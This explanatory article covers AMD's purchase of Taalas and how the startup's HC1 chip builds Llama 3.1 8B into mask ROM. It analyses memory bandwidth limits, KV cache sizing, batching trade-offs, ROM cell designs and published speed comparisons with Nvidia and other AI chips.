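# AMD's purchase of Taalas, the startup that builds AI models into chips

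## What did AMD buy, and what slows AI models down on ordinary chips?

On August 6, 2026, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), the American designer of computer processors and graphics chips, agreed to buy Taalas, a three-year-old startup in Toronto. AMD said on November 17 that the deal had closed. The price is about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to about $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to AMD's quarterly filing as reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Taalas makes chips for running AI models. Unusually, each design runs only one model, because its engineers build the model's learned numbers into the circuitry, whereas an ordinary chip loads them from separate memory. This makes the chips less flexible, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), since a customer who wants another model needs another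 chip.

When it announced the purchase, AMD (2026) described the technology only in general terms, as a way to reduce the "compute and memory bottlenecks" of general-purpose designs. When a model is answering one person, memory slows it far more than compute does.

### Reading the prompt, writing the answer

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Running the finished model to get answers, known as inference, only reads them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that Taalas chose for its first chip, has about 8 billion weights. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word.

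The weights sit in large grids, several to a layer, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. To process a token, the chip turns it into a list of a few thousand numbers, multiplies that list by the first layer's grids, hands the result to the second layer, and carries on to the top. What comes out there is a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the whole trip starts again from the bottom layer. Nearly every weight takes part in every trip. (The main exception in a model like this one is the table that turns tokens into numbers, from which the chip needs a single row.)

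Inference has two stages, which place very different demands on the hardware. In the first, prefill, the chip reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load a grid of weights once and apply it to all of them together. Prefill determines how long the user waits for the first token of the answer. In the second stage, decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Each step loads the same billions of weights and uses each of them once. Meanwhile, the arithmetic units sit mostly idle, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Patel and Singh (2026).

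Engineers call prefill compute-bound and decode memory-bound, meaning that more computing power would speed up prefill and faster memory would speed up decode. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode in Qwen3, a Chinese open model, moves roughly 100 times as much data per calculation as prefill does. But *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports that prefill also becomes sensitive to memory speed when the prompt is very short, around 64 tokens, because the chip then uses each load of weights on only a few tokens. Many operators already run the two stages on different servers.

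### Why the weights sit on another chip

The obvious remedy would be to keep the weights right beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, but the two available kinds of memory have opposite drawbacks.

SRAM is the memory that chip designers can build on the processor itself, using the same manufacturing process. It is very fast, but it takes up a lot of area because each bit usually needs six transistors. DRAM stores a bit with one transistor and a tiny capacitor, which makes it far denser and cheaper, but it needs its own manufacturing process, so it is normally on separate chips.

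High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the industry's compromise. Manufacturers stack DRAM chips on top of one another and place several stacks next to the processor in the same package, with a very wide connection between them. Nvidia says its H200, a data-center graphics processor (GPU), has 141 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 4.8 terabytes per second. A GPU also has some SRAM of its own. It fetches a piece of data from HBM into SRAM, works on it there, and moves on to the next piece, as *PackInfer* (2026) describes. A GPU of this class has only tens of megabytes of SRAM, while the weights of even a small model take up gigabytes. By the time the chip reaches the model's top layer, it has overwritten the bottom layer's weights, so it must fetch all the weights again for the next token.

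HBM is not keeping up with processors, either. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs (on 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a Google paper by Ma and Patterson (2026). HBM's price per gigabyte also rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM had been getting cheaper until the general price surge of 2026.

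Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from DRAM on another chip, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation. Those figures are for an old generation of chips and ordinary DRAM, and HBM uses much less energy. Ma and Patterson estimate roughly 40 watts for an HBM stack that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second. That is about 200 picojoules per 64 bits, which is still a lot of energy to fetch a number that the chip will use only once.

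Two companies tried to do without DRAM. Groq filled its chips with SRAM, about 230 megabytes on each, which the chip can read at about 80 terabytes per second, or 17 times the H200's rate. But Llama 3.1 8B, at one byte per weight, would need about 35 of these chips just to hold its weights. Patel and Singh estimate that a model with 70 billion weights needs around 576 chips in nine racks, which together deliver some 300 tokens per second to each user. Cerebras instead made one chip out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Ma and Patterson write that models became too large for both designs, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

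In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, blames this split between memory and arithmetic for most of the complexity of AI hardware, including stacked memory, elaborate packaging and liquid cooling. The independent papers describe the same problem, but two of his supporting claims are too strong. He writes that reaching DRAM on another chip is "thousands of times slower" than using on-chip memory, but in bandwidth, which matters most for decode, Groq's advantage over the H200 is 17-fold. He also writes that compute chips "cannot be built using DRAM processes", but Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have all put processors into DRAM chips, and Ma and Patterson list these among their examples. Logic built this way is slower, uses more power and has to share a memory chip's small heat budget, so designers of large AI chips have good reason to avoid it.

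### The speed limit for one user

If every new token requires a fresh read of the weights, then the memory sets a ceiling on how fast one person's answer can appear:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, which fill about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. A single H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from its memory. Dividing that by 16 gigabytes gives 300 tokens per second.

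At this point, the arithmetic takes far less time than fetching the weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 16 billion operations. Patel and Singh put the H200's speed at roughly 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. (NVIDIA lists double that, but its figure assumes a regular pattern of zeros in the weights.) At that speed, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds, while fetching the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds, about 200 times as long. A GPU with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate this answer no faster.

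Prefill is different because the chip reads the weights only once for the whole prompt. By the same figures, a 1,000-token prompt needs 1,000 times the arithmetic of a single token, which takes about 16 milliseconds, but the read still takes only 3.3 milliseconds. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 reads, or more than three seconds.

One way to raise the limit is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits but can lower the quality of the answers. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8 gigabytes and the limit doubles to 600 tokens per second. At 4 bits, it would double again to 1,200. The H200 has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its usual options are 8-bit numbers or weights stored as 4-bit integers, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. With 4-bit integers, the chip expands the weights to a larger format before it calculates. This adds little time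 because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

How much quality a model loses depends on the rounding method. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, which compresses weights to 3 or 4 bits with very little loss of accuracy. It measures the error from rounding some weights and adjusts others to compensate. Cruder rounding loses more accuracy. Taalas's first chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic concedes that its answers are somewhat worse than a GPU's.

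The weights are also not the only thing that the chip must read. When a model processes a new token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones, and for this it needs two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for each earlier token at each layer. These lists do not change once the chip has computed them, so it stores them for reuse. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token of the prompt and the answer. Patel and Singh compute its size, for a model with ordinary attention, as

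2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The leading 2 stands for the key and the value. A "key-value head" is one of several parallel sets of these lists. Llama 3 8B, which has the same dimensions as the 3.1 version, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, each token adds about 131 kilobytes to the cache. The cache reaches 537 megabytes after 4,096 tokens. At 128K tokens (131,072, the most that Llama 3.1 8B can take in), it reaches 17.2 gigabytes, which is more than the weights take up.

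Each decode step also reads this cache, so a more accurate rule divides the bandwidth by the combined size of the weights and the cache. With 4,096 tokens of text, the limit for the 16-bit model drops from 300 to about 290 tokens per second. With 128K tokens, it drops to about 145. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits helps less at that length than it did before, raising the limit only to about 190, because it doesn't shrink the cache.

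All of these are upper limits, and real systems fall short of them. There are also legitimate ways around the simple rule, and a fair comparison with any new chip has to allow for them:

- An operator can split the model across several GPUs, each of which reads only its own share of the weights. The GPUs then have to exchange results within every layer. The messages are small and frequent, so the delay on each one counts for more than the capacity of the link, as Ma and Patterson point out.
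- In speculative decoding a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass. When the guesses are good, one read of the weights yields several tokens.
- A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion of them for any one token. At 16 bits it occupies 93 gigabytes of memory and reads about 26 per token, so the rule should count the 26. The whole model still has to sit in memory, since the next token may need different experts.

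### Many users at once

A GPU that spends 99.5% of its time waiting for memory would be a poor investment, so operators seldom run one for a single user. They use batching, in which the chip loads a grid of weights once and applies it to the current token of many users before moving on to the next grid. Reading all the weights once then produces one token for each user.

This works very well for the weights alone. Fetching them takes about 200 times as long as one user's arithmetic, so in theory the H200 could serve about 200 people at once before the calculations took longer than the read. *SPAD* finds the same tendency in its simulations, where decode with large batches starts to depend on arithmetic speed. The KV cache reduces the benefit somewhat, because users share the weights but each conversation has its own cache, and the chip has to read all of the caches at every step.

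The table applies the rule to the 16-bit Llama model on one H200, with every user 4,096 tokens into a conversation. The figures are upper limits calculated from the model's size and the GPU's bandwidth.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 GB | 290 | 290 |
| 8 | 20.3 GB | 237 | 1,890 |
| 32 | 33.2 GB | 145 | 4,630 |
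| 128 | 84.7 GB | 57 | 7,250 |

Going from one user to 128 multiplies the chip's total output by 25 but cuts each user's speed to a fifth. Most of the data in the last row is cache. The arithmetic for 128 users would take about 2 milliseconds of a step that lasts nearly 18, so even with that many users the GPU is mostly waiting for memory. Shorter conversations have smaller caches, so batching helps more. With 500-token conversations, 128 users could each get nearly 200 tokens per second, for a total of about 25,000.

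"Tokens per second" can therefore mean either a chip's combined output for all users or the speed each user gets, and a chip can do very well on one and poorly on the other. Nvidia advertises that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100, although its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high. According to the small print, the H200 ran with a batch size of 32 and the H100 with 8. The H200's larger memory has room for more conversations at once, and the 1.9 refers to their combined output. Because that output is split among four times as many users, each one gets about half the speed of an H100 user.

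That trade is good for the GPU's owner, because it spreads the cost of the hardware over more tokens. Users hardly notice the difference in an ordinary chat, because people read more slowly than 57 tokens per second. The difference is more noticeable with reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer that the user reads. A 10,000-token chain takes about 35 seconds at 290 tokens per second and almost three minutes at 57.

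## How does Taalas build a model into a chip?

Taalas's first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it on a 6-nanometer process. Taalas says the chip has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 square millimeters, which is close to the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Each HC1 sits on a card that plugs into an ordinary server. A card draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards and two conventional processors draws 2,500 watts, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

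For that article, Bajic and Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, outlined the design but kept the circuits secret. Outsiders have since read some of the company's patent filings, and several research groups have published similar designs in much more detail. From these sources, readers can infer much, but not all, of what Taalas has not disclosed.

### A token's path through the chip

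Kharya divides HC1 into two areas. One holds the model's weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes through the pattern used to make the chip. The other is SRAM, which holds everything that has to change while the chip runs, mainly the KV cache and any adapters.

*Ankhdjet* (2026), a paper on open-source software for designing chips of this type, describes how Taalas divides the work of generating a token. The chip reads each weight once per token from ROM near the circuits that use it. Digital units that contain no weights handle some smaller steps and attention, in which the model compares the new token with earlier ones. The KV cache stays in writable memory on the chip.

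Meta's published description of Llama's structure helps trace most of a token's route through the chip. The token starts as a list of 4,096 numbers. The chip sends the list to the ROM that holds the first layer's weights and multiplies it by three grids of them to produce a query, a key and a value. It stores the key and value in SRAM. The attention units compare the query with every key stored so far and blend the stored values accordingly. Four more grids of fixed weights turn the result into a new list of 4,096 numbers, which goes to the second layer. The process repeats through the last layer.

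Very little data has to travel far. The list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next is 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A GPU running the 16-bit model would have to fetch more than 400 megabytes of weights from HBM for each layer.

Taalas has not said how the layers are arranged on the silicon. *How Taalas "prints" LLM onto a chip?* (2026), a hobbyist's blog post, describes the signal as flowing straight from one layer's transistors into the next. *Han Solo frozen in Carbonite* (2026), by a chip analyst on xpu.pub, describes a more flexible layout as likely, with switches linking ready-made blocks such as arrays of multipliers. At startup, the chip would load a "layer map" that sets the switches, so the route between blocks could change even though the weights are permanent.

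HC1 must work through its ROM a slice at a time, reusing the same arithmetic circuits, rather than run the whole model in one sweep. Taalas reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user. A Hacker News commenter had reasoned that a hardwired chip should produce a token on every clock tick, or tens of millions per second. The company has not published HC1's clock speed, but at one billion ticks per second, which is a reasonable guess, each token would take about 59,000 ticks. On average, the chip would then use about 136,000 of its 8 billion weights per tick.

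The adapters work alongside the fixed weights. A LoRA, or low-rank adapter, leaves the original grid *W* alone and adds a correction made from two much smaller grids, *A* and *B*:

output = *W*·*x* + *B*·(*A*·*x*)

Here *x* is the incoming list of numbers. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 has two grids of 16 × 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the original. The adapter is small enough to fit in SRAM, and the operator can swap it at any time. It can tune Llama for a particular task or style but cannot turn Llama into a different model.

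Taalas has not released the size of the SRAM either. Its speed test used a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and an answer of the same length. At 16 bits per number, the KV cache for such a conversation grows to 268 megabytes, which takes about 13 billion transistors to store at six per bit. The SRAM could hold at most about 940 megabytes, or roughly 7,000 tokens, if each weight needed only one transistor and every other transistor on the chip went into SRAM. Storing the cache at 8 bits would double the number of tokens. Bajic says that the length of the context window is configurable, but the 17.2-gigabyte cache for Llama's full 128K tokens could not fit.

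### Why outside memory would be too slow

With HC1's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, the model takes up somewhere between 3 and 6 gigabytes. To write 17,000 tokens per second for one user, the chip has to go through all of that 17,000 times per second:

- at 3 bits: 3 GB × 17,000 = 51 terabytes per second
- at 6 bits: 6 GB × 17,000 = 102 terabytes per second

Even the lower figure is more than ten times the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second. Microsoft's newer Maia 200 reads 7 terabytes per second, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Adding more stacks of HBM would not be practical either. Ma and Patterson describe stacks that each deliver 1.6 terabytes per second and draw about 40 watts. The job would take 32 to 64 of these stacks, which would draw 1,300 to 2,600 watts in total, while the entire HC1 card draws 200.

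Speculative decoding would lower these numbers, but Taalas has not said that HC1 uses it. Even at five tokens per pass, the chip would need 10 to 20 terabytes per second, still more than either accelerator's memory can supply.

The KV cache has to be on the chip too. Halfway through the answer in Taalas's test, the cache holds about 1,500 tokens, or 200 megabytes at 16 bits. Reading it 17,000 times per second takes 3.3 terabytes per second, which would use most of an H200's memory bandwidth, not counting the reads for the weights.

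Memory on the chip can reach such speeds because the designer can divide it into many small blocks, each with its own short wires to the arithmetic circuits beside it. No block has to be especially fast. With HBM, all the data has to pass through the connections between two chips.

### How wiring stores a number

Manufacturers have long used mask ROM for data that never changes, such as the program that starts a device. It consists of a grid of wires with a transistor at each crossing. To read a row, the chip switches on all the transistors along one horizontal wire. Each transistor changes the voltage on the vertical wire at its crossing only if it is connected to that wire. A circuit called a sense amplifier, at the end of each vertical wire, detects whether the voltage changed and outputs a 1 or a 0.

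The data is therefore stored in the connections. MSOE's lecture slides *ROM* (2021) describe a common type of ROM in which the manufacturer makes each connection with a via, a tiny metal plug that joins one level of the chip to another. Every cell has the same transistor, and only the pattern of plugs varies with the data. To change the data in the next batch, the manufacturer changes only the mask for the plugs.

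A ROM cell needs one transistor per bit, while an SRAM cell needs six. On TSMC's 7-nanometer process, a ROM cell still takes up about a third of the area of an SRAM cell, according to *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a chip that would store a Llama model in ROM.

Designers have also found ways to store more than one bit per transistor. Around 1980, Intel stored two bits per transistor in the ROM of the 8087, a chip for fast arithmetic (*Two bits per transistor*, 2018). Zhang, Li and colleagues designed a ROM that stores two weights per transistor, for models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 (*BitROM*, 2025). Two such weights have nine possible combinations, so each transistor holds slightly more than three bits. They wanted the extra density because they estimated that the smallest of the original LLaMA models would need more than 1,000 square centimeters of silicon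 in earlier designs that compute inside ROM. HC1 fits a slightly larger model into about 8 square centimeters.

Wang and colleagues store four bits per transistor, using purely digital signals. They group the rows of the grid in fours. Within a group, each column holds four bits, which can form 16 patterns, from 0000 to 1111. The circuit generates a signal for each pattern and carries it on a horizontal wire that all the columns share. Each column then needs only one transistor per group, which records the four bits by connecting to the wire for their pattern. For example, a column that stores 1011 connects to the "1011" wire, which carries a 1 when the chip reads the third row. This design needs four times as many horizontal wires as a standard ROM. Wang and colleagues place the arithmetic circuits, which use many transistors but little of the upper wiring, underneath.

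### Can one transistor store a weight and multiply by it?

Bajic told The Next Platform that Taalas can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it "with a single transistor", and that the method is fully digital. He called it a clever trick that the company did not want to broadcast. He told the trade magazine EE Times the same thing, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News.

Dividing the chip's 53 billion transistors by the model's 8 billion weights gives about 6.6 transistors per weight. The 53 billion also have to cover the SRAM, the attention units and everything else on the chip. The table compares this ratio with what various arrangements would need.

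| Arrangement | Transistors per weight | Total for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| A multiply-and-add circuit for every 4-bit weight | over 200 | over 1,600 billion |
| A fixed multiplier for every 4-bit weight | 42.5 | 340 billion |
| SRAM, 3 bits | 18 | 144 billion |
| Ordinary mask ROM, 6 bits | 6 | 48 billion |
| Ordinary mask ROM, 3 bits | 3 | 24 billion |
| Taalas's claim | 1 | 8 billion |
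| ROM by Wang and colleagues' method, 3 bits | about 0.75 | about 6 billion |

The multiplier figures come from *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A fixed multiplier can multiply by only one number, which makes it much simpler than a general one. Multiplying by 5, for instance, just means adding a number to four times itself. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes chips built entirely from such circuits, reports that they reduce the area of each multiply-and-add unit by a factor of 4.85. Even so, HC1 has far too few transistors to give every weight its own multiplier, and it couldn't hold the weights in SRAM either.

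Ordinary mask ROM is harder to rule out. If every weight had 3 bits, the ROM would use 24 billion transistors, and the KV cache for Taalas's speed test would bring the total to 37 billion. That would leave 16 billion for arithmetic and everything else, which may be enough. If every weight had 6 bits, the ROM and the cache would need more transistors than the chip has. Whether ordinary mask ROM would fit therefore depends on how many weights have 6 bits, which Taalas has not said.

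HC1's density also looks achievable with methods that were public a year before Taalas showed the chip. Wang and colleagues' design fits 1.86 gigabytes of ROM, about 300 megabytes of SRAM and all the necessary arithmetic circuits in 504 square millimeters. Scaled up to HC1's 815 square millimeters, it would hold about 3 gigabytes of ROM, which is what 8 billion weights need at 3 bits each. They only synthesized the design, using software to translate it into circuits for a 7-nanometer process and estimate the area, so a manufactured chip might well be larger. The transistor count is compatible with Bajic's claim but doesn't confirm it.

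His "four bits" also differs from HC1's basic format, which is 3 bits, and he did not explain why. Each cell may be able to distinguish 16 values, with HC1 using only eight of them and storing a 6-bit weight in two cells. Or he may have been referring to the next generation, which uses standard 4-bit numbers.

The best guess about how the chip multiplies may come from a Hacker News commenter, who pieced it together from Taalas's patents with the help of an AI research tool. The chip has to multiply each incoming number by thousands of weights, but a 3-bit weight can have only eight values, so there are only eight possible answers. The chip could compute all eight once, put each on its own wire, and connect each weight's transistor to the right wire. For example, if the incoming number is 5 and the possible weights are 0 to 7, the wires carry 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 35, and a cell that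 stores the weight 3 connects to the wire that carries 15. With 4-bit weights, there would be 16 wires.

This design would be structured much like Wang and colleagues' ROM, but with products on the shared wires instead of bit patterns. It would also fit Bajic's words, because one transistor would both store the weight and deliver the product, although a few shared multipliers would do the calculation. It would explain why Taalas cares so much about small formats, since an 8-bit weight would need 256 wires. However, the commenter had read only the abstracts and warned that the details came from the AI tool.

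*Ankhdjet* describes a more conventional design, based on a Taalas patent filing. Each cell has one transistor and a choice of connections to the vertical wires, and cells share connections to save space. The sense amplifier turns the signal back into a digital bit, and then separate logic does the multiplication, rather than the transistor. Both accounts could be right about different patents. The Next Platform counted 14 filings under Bajic's name, and companies don't build everything they patent.

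A third filing complicates the question of whether HC1 is "fully digital". A passage quoted in the Tildes forum thread *chat jimmy a nearly instantaneous ai chatbot* describes "dense but noisy memory" for the main model and a smaller rewritable memory for adjustments that cancel out the noise. The manufacturer could set different adjustments for each chip during final testing. If HC1 worked this way, two chips with the same model might give slightly different answers before correction. Bajic's statement suggests that it doesn't, but Taalas has not published a circuit description that would resolve the question.

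In any of these versions, the chip must also add thousands of products to get each number that a grid produces. Adders need many transistors, so HC1 cannot have one for each weight. This is another reason to think that it reads the ROM in slices and reuses the same adders.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's Institute of Computing Technology, found a way to add inputs before multiplying them, using the rule that 3*a* + 3*b* + 3*c* = 3(*a* + *b* + *c*). The model they chose, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has 4-bit weights, so each weight is one of 16 values. For each output, the chip has 16 regions, one for each value, and a wire carries each of the 2,880 inputs to the region that matches its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum by its value, so each output takes 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so most of the adding is counting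 ones. The wires' routes encode the weights, so the chip doesn't store them separately.

In Liu and colleagues' layouts, this takes up slightly less area than the SRAM that would hold the same weights. A grid of fixed multipliers takes up 14 times as much area as the SRAM. The full design has 16 chips of 827 square millimeters, each holding about 7.5 billion weights. That is close to HC1's 8 billion weights in 815 square millimeters, although the design assumes a newer 5-nanometer process than HC1's.

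Nobody has manufactured the 16-chip system. Liu and colleagues laid out the circuits, checked them against the manufacturer's design rules and simulated the rest. They report about 250,000 tokens per second in total, with up to 216 conversations in progress at once. They say this is 5,555 times the speed of an H100, which implies that their H100 produced only 45 tokens per second, far less than the GPU can produce when serving many users at once. Wang and colleagues simulated a case closer to Taalas's. Their chip would generate up to 24,100 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 2 bits, and more than 10,000 with 4,000 tokens in the cache. HC1's 17,000 tokens per second is therefore in line with what independent designers expected from this kind of chip.

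### Two layers of metal and two months

A manufacturer builds a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and then adding many layers of metal wiring, separated by insulation and joined by vias. A mask, a kind of stencil for light, sets the pattern of each layer. A new chip normally needs a complete new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced processes.

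Taalas avoids most of that by using one base design for different models. Bajic told Reuters that the company assembles a nearly complete chip of about 100 layers, then customizes two of the metal layers for a particular model. Everything else, including all the transistors, stays the same.

EE Times' *Taalas Specializes to Extremes for Extraordinary Token Speed* notes that the approach resembles the "structured ASICs" of the early 2000s. An ASIC is a chip designed for a single purpose. Makers of structured ASICs prepared silicon wafers with a standard grid of circuits, and each customer designed only the last few layers of wiring. This was cheaper and quicker than making a fully custom chip, but the result was usually slower and larger because the standard grid never suited any one design perfectly. This is less of a problem for a language model, because it repeats the same few operations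 in each of its layers, so regions of the chip differ mainly in their weights.

Taalas has not said which two layers it changes. Plugs right above the transistors make the most compact ROM. If the custom layers are near the top, TSMC can finish almost the whole wafer in advance and keep it in stock until a model is ready, but every cell then needs wires up to those layers, and the wires take up space. Bajic's phrase "nearly complete chip" suggests that the custom layers are near the top.

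Liu and colleagues put their weights in the eighth to eleventh metal layers. The wires there are thick enough for older and cheaper printing equipment, and all 16 chips can share 60 of their roughly 70 masks. They estimate that this reduces the cost of the masks from $480 million to $65 million.

Bajic also claims that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. The Next Platform describes the two months as running from the model's weights to finished cards that are producing answers. But Cherney reports that TSMC needs two months to complete fabrication. If so, the whole process must take longer, because Taalas first has to compress the weights to the chip's format, work out the new wiring and have the masks made, and the chips then have to be packaged, tested and mounted on cards. xpu.pub's estimate of less than three months for the customization may be safer.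 For comparison, The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* gives six months as the usual time.

A fair test of the claim would be to put a second model on the same base design and time it from the day Taalas received the weights. HC1's Llama chip doesn't provide that test because Taalas had to develop the base design as well, and about two and a half years passed between the company's founding and the chip's debut. The hobbyist's blog post says the Llama chip took two months, but it seems to confuse the time needed to add a model to an existing base with the time needed to develop both.

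A new model's weights must also fit in the base chip's ROM, and the chip's attention units must be able to handle the model's dimensions. The base chip evidently allows some variation, since Bajic planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform after Llama. The switches that xpu.pub describes would help it accommodate different models.

According to xpu.pub, the weights themselves may be partly adjustable. In place of each weight's actual value, the ROM can store a short code that refers to an entry in a table, or codebook, which the chip loads when it starts. With 3-bit codes, the table would have eight entries. If the operator changes an entry from 0.5 to 0.6, every weight with that code changes too. This allows a modest correction without making a new chip, and xpu.pub suggests that it could let the chip run later versions of the same model. But millions of weights would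 share each entry, so the operator could not adjust weights individually, as ordinary fine-tuning does. LoRA adapters offer much finer control than changing the table.

Other designs keep the model on the chip without making it permanent. *Exstill* (2026) describes some that can load new weights as long as the new model has the same architecture, but they run models two to five times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

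### What the card does without

Bajic says HC1 doesn't need HBM, advanced packaging, 3D stacking, liquid cooling or high-speed connections to other chips. It can do without most of the others because it has no HBM. A GPU needs advanced packaging largely to connect its memory stacks to the processor through thousands of very fine wires, so a chip without those stacks can use an ordinary package.

The connections can be simple because the weights never leave the chip. The server and HC1 exchange only prompts and answers. Even 17,000 tokens per second is a tiny amount of data, far below the capacity of the standard PCI Express slots that hold graphics cards in desktop computers. Liquid cooling is unnecessary because fans can cool a 200-watt card, and many gaming graphics cards produce more heat.

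Hardwiring the weights doesn't guarantee these savings. Liu and colleagues' design also fixes its weights in metal, yet it needs liquid cooling and has HBM beside each of its 16 chips. Each chip has 320 megabytes of SRAM for the KV cache. The HBM holds whatever part of the cache doesn't fit, along with the table that turns tokens into numbers. The circuits that connect each chip to its HBM draw 63 of the chip's 308 watts. Liu and colleagues were designing for a model 15 times the size of HC1's and for 216 conversations at once. HC1 needs no outside memory because Llama 3.1 8B is small and the chip keeps only as much conversation as its SRAM can hold.

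## How fast is the Taalas chip compared with Nvidia's GPUs?

Taalas introduced its HC1 chip on February 19, 2026, with a bar chart comparing how fast six kinds of hardware generate an answer for one user. All six ran Llama 3.1 8B with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. HC1 reached 16,960 tokens per second. Taalas usually rounds this to 17,000, but its product page lists "over 17k", which is slightly too high.

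The numbers in the chart come from several sources. Taalas tested its own chip and Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H200. The figures for Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, another maker of specialized AI chips, come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that measures the speed of AI providers' online services. The source of the H200's figure is less clear. The caption reads "Nvidia Baseline (H200), B200 measured by Taalas", which could mean that Taalas tested both GPUs or, as heise online read it, that Taalas took the H200's number from Nvidia.

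| Hardware | Tokens per second per user | Who measured it | HC1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas | |
| Cerebras | 1,936 to 1,981 | Artificial Analysis | about 9 times |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis | 19 times |
| Groq | about 600 | Artificial Analysis | 28 times |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 (or 594, see below) | Taalas | 48 times (or 29) |
| Nvidia H200 | 230 to 233 | Taalas or Nvidia | 73 times |

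News sites give different speeds for Nvidia's B200. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* reports 594 tokens per second, but Werner (2026), in *Taalas HC1*, reports 353. The lower number is probably right, and 594 is probably Groq's speed, since heise online lists Groq at 609. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts HC1 at 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs, which fits 353. The B200's memory speed also fits the lower number, because at about 8 terabytes per second the chip cannot exceed 500 tokens per second for one user with 16-bit weights.

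Reported speedups differ because writers compared HC1 with different chips. Bajic compared it with the fastest rival, Cerebras, and called it "nearly 10X faster", although the chart's figures give 8.6. The "73 times" that SiliconANGLE repeated when AMD announced the purchase is the lead over the H200. It matches the 233 tokens per second in a forum post titled *Taalas HC1*, while AI Central gives 74 times. Nvidia announced the H200 in 2023, so the 48-fold lead over the B200 better reflects how HC1 compared with Nvidia's hardware when HC1 came out. Nvidia was by then also selling Blackwell Ultra, a newer version of the B200, but it has the same memory speed and should be about as fast for one user.

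The lead over Cerebras is the least certain of these, because the two tests were so different. Artificial Analysis timed a commercial service that other customers were also using, while Taalas timed its own card in its own laboratory.

### What people measured on the public demo

Anyone can try HC1 through a chatbot called Jimmy, which displays the speed of each answer. Journalists asked it questions and recorded the speeds.

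| Tester | Request | Speed shown (tokens per second) | Time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| heise online | not given | almost 16,000 | not given |
| ITdaily | explain the advantage of such a chip in about 300 words | 15,735 | 0.031 s |
| CNX Software | "what is 2+2?" | 19,997 | not given |
| CNX Software | "Why is the sky blue?" and similar | 15,000 to 16,000 | not given |
| CNX Software | write a 100-page book about the meaning of life | 15,651 | 0.064 s |

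The last three rows come from CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator*. (The chatbot produced a 14-chapter outline instead of a book.) Readings like these explain why some reports give HC1's speed as 15,000 to 16,000. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) gives "over 16,000", which may just be 16,960 rounded down.

None of these testers timed the chip independently, since the speed on the screen comes from Taalas's own software. Multiplying the speed by the time shown gives a token count to compare with the length of the response. At 15,651 tokens per second, the chip would produce about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds, a plausible length for the outline. ITdaily's reading works out to about 490 tokens in 0.031 seconds, but the 256 words it received would usually be around 340 tokens. The site may also count the prompt's tokens,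 or the time may include reading the prompt.

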